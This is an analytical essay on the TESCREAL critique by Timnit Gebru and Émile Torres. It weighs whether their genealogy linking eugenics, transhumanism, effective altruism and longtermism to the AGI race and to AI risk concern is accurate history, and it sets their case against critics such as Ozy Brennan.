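# The TESCREAL genealogy of AI risk concern: is it accurate history, and does it matter?

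## What the TESCREAL claim says

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced it in 2023. They argue that the seven form a single tradition with roots in eugenics, the project of improving the human stock by controlling who has children. They also argue that this tradition lies behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Torres has also argued that the fear of AGI grew out of the same tradition.

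The broad form of that fear is AI existential risk concern, or AI risk concern for short. It is the view that advanced AI could plausibly cause human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. A person can hold it and still think the catastrophe unlikely. The people journalists call "AI doomers" think it likely or close to certain, and they are a small part of those who hold the broader view. AGI is harder to define. OpenAI's charter describes it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and other developers define it differently. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists Gebru and Torres among the researchers who contest the motives and values behind the idea.

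### Where the term came from

Gebru works on algorithmic bias, co-founded the group Black in AI and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres has written a history of Western thinking about human extinction, and spent years in the longtermist community before turning against it. Both explained the acronym's origin at a public event in July 2023, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Gebru had approached Torres about a paper on eugenic thought in the AGI movement. As they drafted it, they repeatedly had to stop and explain that the person they were discussing also belonged to three or four other movements, and the acronym was a way to shorten that list. Their standard example was Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher of existential risk, whom they connected to nearly all of the acronym's seven movements.

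In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (June 2023), Torres claims to have coined the term, while the glossary entry in DAIR's *TESCREAL* credits both Torres and Gebru. Who coined it matters less than the order of publication. Gebru gave a conference talk on the joint work in 2023, which *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (2023) cites. By the time of Torres's article, the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had picked up the word, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList". The paper, "The TESCREAL bundle", came out on 14 April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. For about a year, then, the term spread through talks, posts and magazine pieces, and the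 best known of those pieces has a different emphasis from the paper.

### The seven movements

Most of the dates below follow Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an outside guide to the paper.

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, but an organised movement followed only in the late 1980s.
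- Extropianism was the first form of that organised movement. It was largely libertarian, it centred on a magazine, an institute and a mailing list, and its leading founder was the philosopher Max More. It flourished from the late 1980s through the 1990s.
- Singularitarianism is the view that superhuman intelligence is coming, would be good if done well, and should be helped along. An Extropian named Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership in 2005.
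- Cosmism here means the modern kind, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. Humans merge with technology and, in a line that *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes from the book, "will spread to the stars and roam the universe." Russian cosmism, which began in the nineteenth century, is an older and separate movement.
- Rationalism, with a capital R, is the community around LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to improve human reasoning. It has nothing to do with the philosophical doctrine that knowledge comes from reason more than from experience.
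- Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good. Its central organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, formed in Oxford in 2011 around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, with global poverty as its first focus.
- Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Torres dates the word to 2017. The short definition is close to the one MacAskill gave in 2022, which *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes, though some longtermists go further and hold that effects on the far future outweigh nearly everything else.

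The seven parts of TESCREAL are different sorts of thing, which makes their history harder to trace. Longtermism is a moral thesis that anyone might accept just by thinking about it. Rationalism is a set of people who read and wrote for one website, and modern cosmism, at least at its start, is one man's book. A historian can trace who joined a community far more easily than who came to believe a thesis. The definitions themselves cause little trouble. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a hostile essay by Ozy Brennan in the magazine Asterisk, describes transhumanism much as Torres does, down to the example of people who acquire a bat's echolocation.

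Torres put the letters only roughly in the order the movements appeared, and that order doesn't show which movement came from which. Goertzel's manifesto came out a year after LessWrong opened, so cosmism in this sense cannot have given rise to Rationalism.

### Five claims under one name

People who use the term, whether they approve of it or not, tend to treat it as a single thesis. It contains at least five:

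1. The lineage claim: the seven movements form one lineage.
2. The eugenics claim: that lineage begins in eugenics.
3. The race claim: the lineage drives the race to build AGI.
4. The source claim: the lineage is the source of AI risk concern.
5. The discredit claim: this origin counts against the concern.

None of these claims follows from the one before it. The seven movements could be closely related without having a eugenicist among their founders. They could have supplied the money and ambition behind the AI companies while the worry about extinction came from somewhere else. And the worry could be correct even if it came only from these movements.

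The Truthdig article states the lineage claim most plainly. Torres describes the movements as "a single entity extended across time", each arising from and shaped by those before it. Torres then compares them to suburban sprawl, a cluster of towns with no clear borders. That is a different picture, because towns that have grown into one another usually began apart, and their present overlap is no evidence of a common founder. The article also defines "TESCREAList" in two ways, first as "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle" and later as "anyone who’s linked to more than one of these ideologies". Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both qualify on the second definition, but so would many people who have never endorsed most of the bundle. A broader definition makes it easier to find TESCREALists at the start of any AI company, but finding them there then tells us less.

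The eugenics claim also has two parts, one about history and one about classification. The historical part is that Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The second part is that Torres classifies transhumanism as a form of liberal eugenics, the view that parents or individuals may choose genetic improvements without state compulsion. Somebody could accept either part without the other, for example by accepting the label while doubting that any idea passed from Huxley's generation to More's. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres names nineteenth-century Russian cosmism as a second root of transhumanism.

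The First Monday paper is mainly about what drives the race to build AGI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page on which Gebru's institute presents the paper, opens with the question of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and what motivates the attempt to build it. Its answer is a set of values rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres's claim does not require every engineer to share those values, and Globaia notes that many AI researchers have never heard of the seven movements. The claim depends on the values of the people who set the goals and fund the work. In the 2023 article, Torres also concedes that Microsoft and Google want profit, and calls the ideology the other part of the picture and "no less integral". This moderate version treats the ideology as one cause among several. The later entry makes a stronger claim, that the race "emerged out of" the movement, and leaves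 profit out of the summary.

Torres states the source claim most directly in the Truthdig article, whose subheading refers to the "common origins" of AI boosters and doomers. According to Torres, people in these movements first wanted AGI because it would bring abundance, immortality and the settlement of space. As AGI seemed to get closer, some of them began to worry that it would turn on its makers, killing everyone and destroying the hoped-for utopia. On this account, the fear of AGI grew out of the hope for it, and boosters and doomers differ mainly in how likely they think disaster is. Torres adds that longtermists "pioneered the field of ‘AI safety’".

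The TESCREAL argument involves three closely related things: the doomers, the research field of AI safety, and concern about AI risk in general. The doomers' origins partly explain the field, since a few committed people can start one, but they explain much less about the general concern, which a person can pick up from a newspaper, a novel or using AI systems.

The discredit claim is the one that critics of AI safety most often leave implicit. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which surveys the quarrel between AI ethics researchers and AI alignment researchers (who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), separates it from the source claim. It reports that some ethics researchers trace the alignment perspective to the ideas of these communities, and separately that some think this undermines its moral and intellectual legitimacy. Moral and intellectual legitimacy are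 different. Much of what Gebru and Torres object to is conduct. The charge on the DAIR page is that the movement builds harmful systems and uses the language of safety to escape accountability. Even if that charge is entirely fair, it doesn't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous. Rejecting the danger merely because of who first described it would be the genetic fallacy.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, shows how easily the claims can be confused. It cites Gebru and Torres for the proposition that the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement connect to a second wave of eugenics, though their 2024 paper is mainly about the race to build AGI. A few lines later, *Whose Safety?* returns to the race and says the threat of apocalypse spurs the bundle's members to build AGI first. The claims are easy to confuse because some of the companies in the race, Anthropic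 above all, were founded by people who said they were worried about AGI, so the same names appear in both. But evidence for one claim is not always evidence for the other. Jaan Tallinn, a funder of existential risk research, invested early in the AI company DeepMind, which is good evidence for the race claim but doesn't show whether anyone would have feared AGI without him.

### Telling descent from resemblance

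Four of the five claims are about history, and judging them requires distinguishing descent from resemblance. Descent is influence that a historian can trace through people, texts, institutions or money. Resemblance is similarity between two ideas when nobody has shown that one influenced the other.

Similarity between two ideas is a poor guide to whether one descends from the other, as the history of natural selection shows. Charles Darwin read Thomas Malthus's essay on population in 1838, wrote about it in a notebook that autumn, and said in his autobiography that it had given him a theory to work with. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, had published something very like natural selection in 1831, in the appendix to a book on timber for the navy. Darwin said he had not known of it, and historians have generally believed him. Matthew's idea is much closer to Darwin's than anything in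 Malthus, but as far as anyone has shown, Darwin drew only on Malthus.

Historians have several kinds of evidence for how ideas spread, each with its own weakness. Shared membership shows that an idea could have passed from one group to another, but not that it did. Shared institutions, such as an office, a conference or a mailing list, have the same limit, though they also show that people met regularly. Citations and acknowledgements are more direct evidence. *The History of AI Rights Research* reports that six of the seven references in a 2011 piece by Brian Tomasik, who writes about the possible suffering of digital minds, were to people associated with transhumanism or effective altruism, as were both people thanked in it. The same history also includes a case where the evidence is inconclusive. Tomasik coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" in 2011, later found it in a 2013 paper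 by Meghan Winsby, and wondered whether this was a coincidence.

Funding is easy to document, but it is also easy to read too much into. Donors mostly pick people who already agree with them, so a grant is better evidence of how a view grew than of where it came from. People's own accounts of what changed their minds are the most direct evidence, but also the easiest to distort. Members of a movement like to think they reasoned their way into it, and Torres, who left one, has an incentive to keep the story of leaving consistent. The best check on all this evidence is chronology, because a view's ancestors must predate it.

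Even if a later idea is shown to descend from an earlier one, the ancestor may have been necessary or only contributing. It was necessary if the later idea would not have arisen without it, and contributing if it only brought the idea sooner, shaped it or won it a larger audience. Showing that an ancestor was unnecessary requires an example of someone who reached the later idea without it. Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection in 1858 without having learned it from Darwin, so Darwin was not necessary to the theory, however much he did for its success. Wallace's case does not show whether Malthus was necessary, because Wallace had read Malthus too.

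The race claim requires only that the seven movements contributed, at least in the version that allows for profit as a motive too. The source claim requires more, and how much more depends on what the movements are supposed to be the source of. They may well have been necessary to the institutes, grants and political weight that AI risk concern now has, but have only contributed to the idea itself, or done less than that. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern deep learning, had not been in the bundle. Bengio, Gebru said, had changed "all of a sudden" after talking to Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. If that is how it happened, Bengio's view does descend from the movements, through one acquaintance, but a membership list can't show whether he would have reached the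 same view a year or two later just from watching the systems improve.

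## The case Gebru and Torres make

Gebru and Torres ask why some of the richest companies in the world have made AGI their goal when nobody has said exactly what it would be for, earlier attempts to build it mostly failed, and those attempts have already done harm. According to Anuja Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they looked for an explanation beyond misplaced optimism in the writings of the people leading the effort, journalists' investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the goal belongs to a much older project of making a superior kind of human being.

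### What the seven movements share

According to Jaiswal, the 2024 paper describes four things the movements share: historical roots and present-day communities, eschatology (beliefs about how the world ends and what comes after), discriminatory attitudes, and influence.

The argument about roots depends on a distinction between two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton and faded in the 1970s. Its followers sought to change the population through reproduction, which would take many generations. The second wave came once genetic engineering had made it conceivable to change people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres argue that first-wave eugenicists had the idea of transhumanism and second-wave technologies provided a method. At the Truthdig event, Torres explained the idea by asking why, if selective breeding could produce the best possible version of humanity, we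 should stop there and not go on to create a superior species. Since the other six movements all have close ties to transhumanism, Gebru and Torres write that the bundle's members "have a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics."

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) makes the same comparison using the investor Peter Thiel. When an interviewer asked Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated, said yes, and added that people should be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Twentieth-century eugenicists had plans for certain groups within the species, while Torres reads Thiel as having a plan for the whole species.

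The evidence that the movements overlap today is simpler. Musk and Altman each fall under several of the seven headings, and Gebru said at the event that members of the different movements go to the same conferences. As evidence of discriminatory attitudes, the paper cites offensive statements by leading figures, support for Charles Murray (whose writing on race and intelligence Gebru and Torres call scientific racism) and a preoccupation with IQ. Gebru and Torres claim a historical link as well as a resemblance, writing that the obsession with IQ "can be traced back to first-wave eugenicists."

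In the paper, influence mostly means money. It names Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Andreessen, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, and puts their combined contribution to the bundle at tens of billions of dollars. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, goes further, writing that the AI companies began as attempts to realise the utopia and that profit became a significant motive only after ChatGPT came out in 2022. Torres adds that every major company in the race emerged directly from the movement, which is true of some of them but not of Meta or the Chinese developers. Torres also now describes TESCREAL as a name for the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. This definition is looser than either of the two in the 2023 article, and it makes the movement's influence in Silicon Valley true by definition.

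The Truthdig article has a somewhat different list, which includes a sense of saving the world as a separate item. Torres quotes MacAskill's advice that people who want to save the world should work on Wall Street and give the money away, and a former colleague of Yudkowsky's who wrote that mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers would have to save it. Torres worries about what such people stop noticing. Bostrom, for example, once called the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", since none of them had changed humanity's long-term prospects. Gebru commented at the event that the eugenicists of the last century also wanted to do the most good.

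### Backbone and "galaxy brain"

Torres describes the TESCREAL ideologies as a single entity that extends across time. Transhumanism is the backbone, and Torres treats Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as versions of it. Rationalism belongs because building this sort of utopia would take many clever people, so it is worth finding out how to think better. In Torres's account, effective altruism arose when Rationalists applied the same tools to ethics, and longtermism arose when effective altruists read about cosmology. Torres calls longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top because it joins the themes of the others into one view of what the future should be.

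The cosmology matters because it implies an enormous future population. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, compared with the 1.3 billion people now in multidimensional poverty. The article also quotes a calculation in which Bostrom uses a lower figure of 10⁵² lifetimes and gives it only a 1% chance of being right, so the expected number of lives is 10⁵⁰. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then save 10³⁰ expected lives. (Bostrom gives a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰ and much less than the premises yield.) With either result, a tiny chance of making AGI safe outweighs anything a person could do about poverty. Torres uses this reasoning to explain why longtermists came to care so much about AI.

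Gebru said at the event that the ideologies behind the acronym's first four letters are transhumanist, but those behind the last four do not have to be. All of them share the habit of maximising some quantity of value. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but added that someone can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. So even by its inventors' account, the bundle is connected by two traditions, transhumanism and utilitarianism, and only transhumanism leads back to the eugenicists by the route they describe.

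### How the hope produced the fear

The 2023 article covers the turn from utopia to doom in a few lines. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, gives the steps.

People who hoped to redesign humanity and fill space with digital minds needed technologies that did not exist yet. They expected these to come from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and they counted superintelligent AI as part of robotics. They soon realised that anything powerful enough to do all this could also kill everyone, through malice or by accident. One response was to give up the technologies, and the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed something close to that in Wired in 2000, with moratoria on whole fields of research. But there would be no utopia without the technologies, and Torres writes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky found that unacceptable.

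Bostrom's concept of existential risk, from 2002, then made the refusal to give up these technologies a matter of principle. On Torres's reading, it covers any event that would prevent a posthuman utopia, so never building the technologies would itself be an existential catastrophe. They therefore had to be built, and the study of existential risk developed to work out how to survive them. AI came to dominate the study because a superintelligence looked like both the best tool and the worst danger. It could do all the remaining engineering, including the creation of paradise, or it could put an end to what Yudkowsky called a "glorious transhumanist future". Yudkowsky concentrated on preventing the bad outcome, and the field of AI safety followed.

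Torres draws a conclusion from this about the word "alignment". If an aligned AI is one that avoids existential catastrophe, and an existential catastrophe is any failure to reach the posthuman utopia, then an aligned AI is by definition one that delivers the utopia. The argument is valid, but it depends on Torres's reading of Bostrom. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers two kinds of outcome: the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life, and the permanent and drastic curtailment of its potential. Utopia is relevant only to the second. Someone who does not want everyone to die can work on alignment to prevent the first, and Torres does limit the claim to AI safety "as traditionally conceived".

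Joy fits this genealogy awkwardly because he feared the technology without sharing the hopes for it. His case doesn't refute the genealogy, though, since he dated his unease to the day he met Ray Kurzweil, who was very hopeful.

### Why doomers and accelerationists count as one family

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, and the doomers think that would kill us all. Torres groups them together because they want the same future, though they disagree about how likely disaster is. Both camps, Torres said at the event, imagine people becoming digital, living forever and colonising space. Andreessen thinks disaster is very unlikely and calls developing AI a moral obligation, while Yudkowsky thinks disaster is nearly certain under present conditions. Moderates such as the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 asked for a six-month pause, fall between the two.

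Torres's best evidence is a reply by Yudkowsky, quoted in the Truthdig article. Someone had asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. Yudkowsky answered that enough should survive to form a viable breeding population with a sustainable food supply, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday." Yudkowsky, the most famous AI doomer, was judging the loss by whether humanity could still reach the utopian future. The reply is strong evidence about his own views and shows how extreme this reasoning can become, but it is weaker evidence about people who fear AGI because they want their children to live to adulthood.

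Gebru reaches the same grouping by looking at what people do. "It's the same people," Gebru said. "Two sides of the same coin." In Gebru's telling, Musk warned of an apocalypse after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, then co-founded OpenAI. After Microsoft invested in OpenAI, he warned of one again, signed the pause letter, and started xAI. Gebru said xAI came the day after the letter. Musk had actually incorporated it about two weeks before the letter came out in March 2023, and he announced it that July. If anything, this helps Gebru's point. Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI in the name of safety and set up another developer.

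Deep learning had its own researchers, who had been around for decades and mostly took no interest in the movements. In Gebru's account, companies like DeepMind and OpenAI brought those researchers together with people from the bundle. Gebru did not claim that the technology came from the movements. Gebru had first heard the case for AI risk more than ten years earlier, from someone back from an effective altruism conference, and thought it ridiculous. At the time, people who made that case were on the fringe of the field and easy to avoid. Gebru started on the paper once they had moved to the centre of the field's funding.

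### A religion for atheists

Gebru and Torres both call TESCREAL a secular religion, but they mean different things by it. Torres means that it has the parts of a religion. In the article, Torres writes that some twentieth-century atheists missed the purpose and hope religion had given people, so they invented a replacement. It promises eternal life and a heaven that people will build themselves. Those who die too early can have their bodies frozen for later revival, as Bostrom has signed up to do. AGI takes the place of God, or of a demon if it goes wrong. In the paper, Gebru and Torres describe this as an eschatology that the seven movements share, in which AGI could bring either paradise or apocalypse.

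Gebru is more interested in what the religion does for its followers. Gebru said it "aligns very well with large corporations", because it doesn't require billionaires to give up their wealth. The example was again Musk, whose company faced a large racial discrimination case in California that could seem minor to someone who believes he is saving humanity. Gebru also used the word "religion" to explain why respected scientists had suddenly taken up the cause, and wondered whether they wanted to feel important.

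Other writers have given similar accounts. The oldest is the most useful because it predates the acronym by fifteen years. In 2008 the religion scholar Robert Geraci, cited in an essay from the Social Science Research Council, described the futurists Hans Moravec and Kurzweil as promising a "fantastic paradise" of robotics and AI. According to the essay, an upheaval clears the way for paradise in stories of this kind, as it does in much Jewish and Christian writing about the end of days. In Torres's version, by contrast, doom is what happens if paradise fails to arrive.

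In *Tech Agnostic* (2024), Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, compares the whole technology industry with organised religion, including its rituals and hierarchies, and calls for a reformation. The science writer Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, is closer to Gebru and Torres. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he argues that the promised future of space colonies, endless growth and godlike machines has little science behind it, and that believing in it lets rich men treat the expansion of their businesses as a moral duty. Unlike Torres, Becker thinks the AI apocalypse is as fanciful as the AI paradise.

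### What they infer from the ancestry

Gebru and Torres infer from this history that the AGI race is a vehicle for eugenic ideals, although its leaders describe it as science and engineering, and that it harms the same sort of people eugenics always harmed. Jaiswal's summary sets out the harms. Systems meant for every task have no defined scope, so nobody can design proper tests for what they should and should not do. Training them takes enormous resources, and the environmental damage disproportionately affects marginalised groups. Describing machines as human-like helps companies evade responsibility for what they do to workers and users. Talking about existential safety lets the same companies pose as guardians of humanity while they sell unsafe products.

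At the event, Gebru gave an example of the third kind. Kenyan workers had filtered ChatGPT's outputs for OpenAI, and one of them told the Wall Street Journal that five months of the work had affected him so badly that he lost his family. At about the same time, OpenAI was announcing a large effort to align superintelligence.

The point about testing is the strongest of these, and it doesn't depend on the genealogy. It becomes more serious as systems become more capable, and it then closely resembles an argument an AI safety researcher would make. The paper's practical advice, to build well-defined systems for well-defined purposes, rests more on this point than on the history.

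According to the summary of Torres's reference entry for Oxford University Press, some critics of AGI focus on its environmental impact and others on harms such as deepfakes and worker exploitation, while the TESCREAL framework addresses the root causes. If the ideology is the root cause, regulating its consequences leaves it in place, so people have to oppose the ideology itself. Gebru's advice at the event was more ordinary. It was to ignore the cosmic talk and have existing agencies regulate these companies as they would any other, starting with where they get their data and how they treat their workers.

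### Whether they think the danger is real

Gebru and Torres both say that the people warning about AGI are dangerous or self-interested. Torres wrote in 2023 that the TESCREAL bundle, and longtermism above all, "could be profoundly dangerous", since people who expect a utopia of astronomical value may think almost anything justified to protect it. Gebru and Torres disagree about the separate claim that AGI is not going to kill anyone.

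Gebru is sceptical of the risk. "Don't buy into this super intelligence hype," Gebru told the audience in 2023, urging them to watch the present dangers that come from old habits of centralising power and maximising profit. Gebru had not softened this position by October 2026, just after receiving a Right Livelihood Award. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru thinks claims of existential risk are overblown and accuses Musk, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture," Gebru said, meaning that the industry is gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it.

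But a company can exaggerate a real danger for its own advantage, and a system can be both unreliable and powerful. People have to examine the systems to find out how capable they are.

Torres, by contrast, now warns explicitly of extinction. If the companies build a superintelligence aligned with the TESCREAL worldview, Torres writes in *The Media Is Failing Us*, "the likely outcome will be the extinction of our species." Humans would be replaced, and Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes two groups who would accept this. AI successionists would hand the world over to machines as our rightful heirs. Most TESCREALists, Torres says, want the heirs to be transformed versions of themselves, people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. Biological humanity disappears in both cases, and Torres calls both outlooks "pro-extinctionist".

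On this evidence Torres, too, holds AI risk concern in the broad sense. Torres and Yudkowsky disagree largely about which superintelligence to fear, since Yudkowsky fears a misaligned one and Torres fears an aligned one as well. Torres and Gebru perhaps disagree less than they seem to, because Torres's warning depends on somebody building a superintelligence, and Gebru is sceptical mostly of the products now on sale. Still, they share the genealogy and draw different conclusions about the danger, so the genealogy alone can't settle the question.

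### Torres as a witness

Some of this case depends on Torres's inside knowledge. Torres was an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019 and says they used to hold the beliefs described in *The Media Is Failing Us*. A 2023 survey ranked Torres sixth among contributors to the literature on existential risk. In the event transcript, Torres recalls being somewhat enthusiastic about the techno-utopian vision and gives three reasons for leaving. After Torres began reading scholars who were not white men, the vision came to look impoverished. Torres also found that population ethics, which asks how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, supported longtermism less than they had hoped. Finally, Torres saw that utopian movements that became violent had tended to combine a belief in perfect ends with a willingness to calculate which means those ends justified.

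A witness like Torres knows things an outsider would miss. Torres remembers, for example, how hard members found it to interest people like Hinton and Bengio in superintelligence. That supports the idea that the movement tried to spread its fear to the wider field, but it also shows that leading scientists heard the argument for years and were unmoved, and it doesn't explain what changed their minds.

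The same history gives critics a reason for distrust, since people who leave a movement often judge it harshly and may mistake its most extreme members for typical ones. Torres also has a stake in the outcome. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) says they are founding an anti-TESCREAL institute and invites readers to help fund it. This doesn't make the testimony false, and much of the testimony concerns published writings that anyone can check. It is weakest where Torres describes what other people privately want. The claim that most TESCREALists would welcome the end of the species partly depends on such descriptions, because Torres says some of them hold the view only implicitly.

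## The case their critics make

Most people who have answered Gebru and Torres belong to the movements under attack or work close to them. They know these movements from the inside and, like Torres, have reasons for taking the side they do.

### A shared debate or a shared creed

Ozy Brennan is a rationalist writer. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) describes them as deeply enmeshed in the Bay Area's rationalist and effective altruist scene, with friends who work at Anthropic. Their essay ran in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism.

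Brennan begins by granting that the word TESCREAL can help outsiders see premises that people in Silicon Valley share but rarely notice. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. But they could not have this argument unless they agreed that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that our descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in voting, free criticism and equal laws, which together we call liberal democracy.

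Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who believes one of the seven ideas as believing the rest. Two people can share the premises of a debate without sharing a doctrine, and Brennan says it is not uncommon for an effective altruist to accept the argument for AI risk and reject transhumanism.

Torres published a "TESCREAL FAQ" around June 2024, when Brennan cross-posted the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum. In the FAQ, Torres denies ever claiming that everyone who identifies with a letter of the acronym is a TESCREAList. Torres says the term excludes effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare, and not about AGI or longtermism. That exclusion covers the malaria donor but not Brennan's own example, an effective altruist who fears AI and therefore cares about AGI.

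By 2026 the quarrel centred on Andreessen. Brennan told Religion News Service that it feels dishonest to group him with their community. They said Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many AI safety advocates think it could kill everyone, or rebuild the asteroid belt as a home for immortal superbeings. Torres answered that family quarrels "can be vicious" even though the members agree about nearly everything else.

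Torres also counts effective accelerationism, or e/acc, among the TESCREAL ideologies, although it has no letter in the acronym. E/acc is a movement for fast, unregulated AI development that set out to counter effective altruism and partly to mock it. Torres includes it because, in Torres's view, both groups want superintelligence for the same purpose, though they disagree about when to build it. DAIR quotes Torres's judgement that their visions of the future are "more or less identical."

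The evidence for that is mixed. An early e/acc website declared "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure," but Brennan calls Yudkowsky "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met." People who want human minds to survive in some form want a different future from people who don't care whether they do. Brennan suggests that Torres groups them together because Torres doesn't regard an upload with a person's memories and personality as that person. If Torres is right about uploads, humanity ends either way. But that is a theory of personal identity, and it doesn't show that Yudkowsky shares the indifference expressed on the e/acc website.

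Brennan admits that the groups are related. "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran," they said, adding that many rationalists dislike Andreessen because his views are so similar to their own. The Lutheran comparison is a bigger concession than the one with liberal democracy, since Lutherans do go back to one founder. Brennan objects less to the claim that the groups are related than to what Torres infers from it about individual members.

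### Facts or values

Torres's argument that the movements are dangerous relies heavily on their thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's claim that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than giving a vast number of people a barely noticeable eye irritation. Brennan replies that academic ethics is full of repugnant hypotheticals, and that nobody will ever be in a position to act on this one. But Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists, unlike ethics professors, act on some of their conclusions, and that the danger lies there. Members talk about "getting off the crazy train", by which they mean refusing to follow an argument any further. Brennan admits that nobody has a principled way of deciding when to do this.

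According to Brennan, though, concern about AI risk doesn't require such extreme reasoning. The people who have reorganised their lives around it generally expect very powerful AI well before 2100, and are not betting on a one-in-a-billion chance multiplied by an astronomical number of future people. Philosophers in these movements discuss such bets, but mostly as a paradox they want to escape. Brennan cites a paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas as an example.

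Brennan concludes that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists "is about factual matters." Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years will put AI first, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Longtermism could make climate change more urgent. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan thinks a longtermist who accepts that figure should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for such a ban, because they think other threats are bigger.

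This is a fair account of why many people work on AI safety, but Brennan doesn't stick to it when explaining the quarrel. Brennan ends the essay by saying that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like", which makes it a dispute about values. Torres's later statements fit that ending better. In 2026 Torres told Religion News Service that even in the best outcome of the AGI race, our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated." Torres and Yudkowsky now both expect the race to end in extinction, so their disagreement can't be about whether AI is dangerous.

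### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Brennan's complaint is harder to judge because Torres uses more than one test of membership. The Truthdig article's stricter test is endorsing most or all of the bundle, which means at least four of its seven parts. Its looser test is being linked to more than one part, which may be true of a donor, an employer or an old friend who accepts none of them.

The article gives six examples of people who pass the looser test: Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Altman and Bankman-Fried. If the stricter test is applied to what the article reports about three of them, the results are these:

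- Bostrom passes. He took part in the early Extropian movement, has arranged to have his body frozen and wrote one of longtermism's founding documents, and Gebru and Torres connect him to nearly all seven movements.
- MacAskill falls one short. The article calls him a co-founder of effective altruism, a leading longtermist and an advocate of transhumanism, which makes three.
- Musk has two. The article treats Neuralink, his brain-implant company, as a transhumanist project, and he called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy."

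Altman and Bankman-Fried score no higher than Musk. Yudkowsky reaches four only if his past views count. In 2000 he wrote that people should help bring about the singularity, but he now campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence. So at most two of the article's six examples pass the stricter test.

Overlap between the letters also affects the count. Because Torres treats the first four as forms of transhumanism, a committed transhumanist can pass the stricter test without having heard of effective altruism. An effective altruist who is also a Rationalist and a longtermist has only three of the letters and fails, despite being much more likely than the transhumanist to work in AI safety today.

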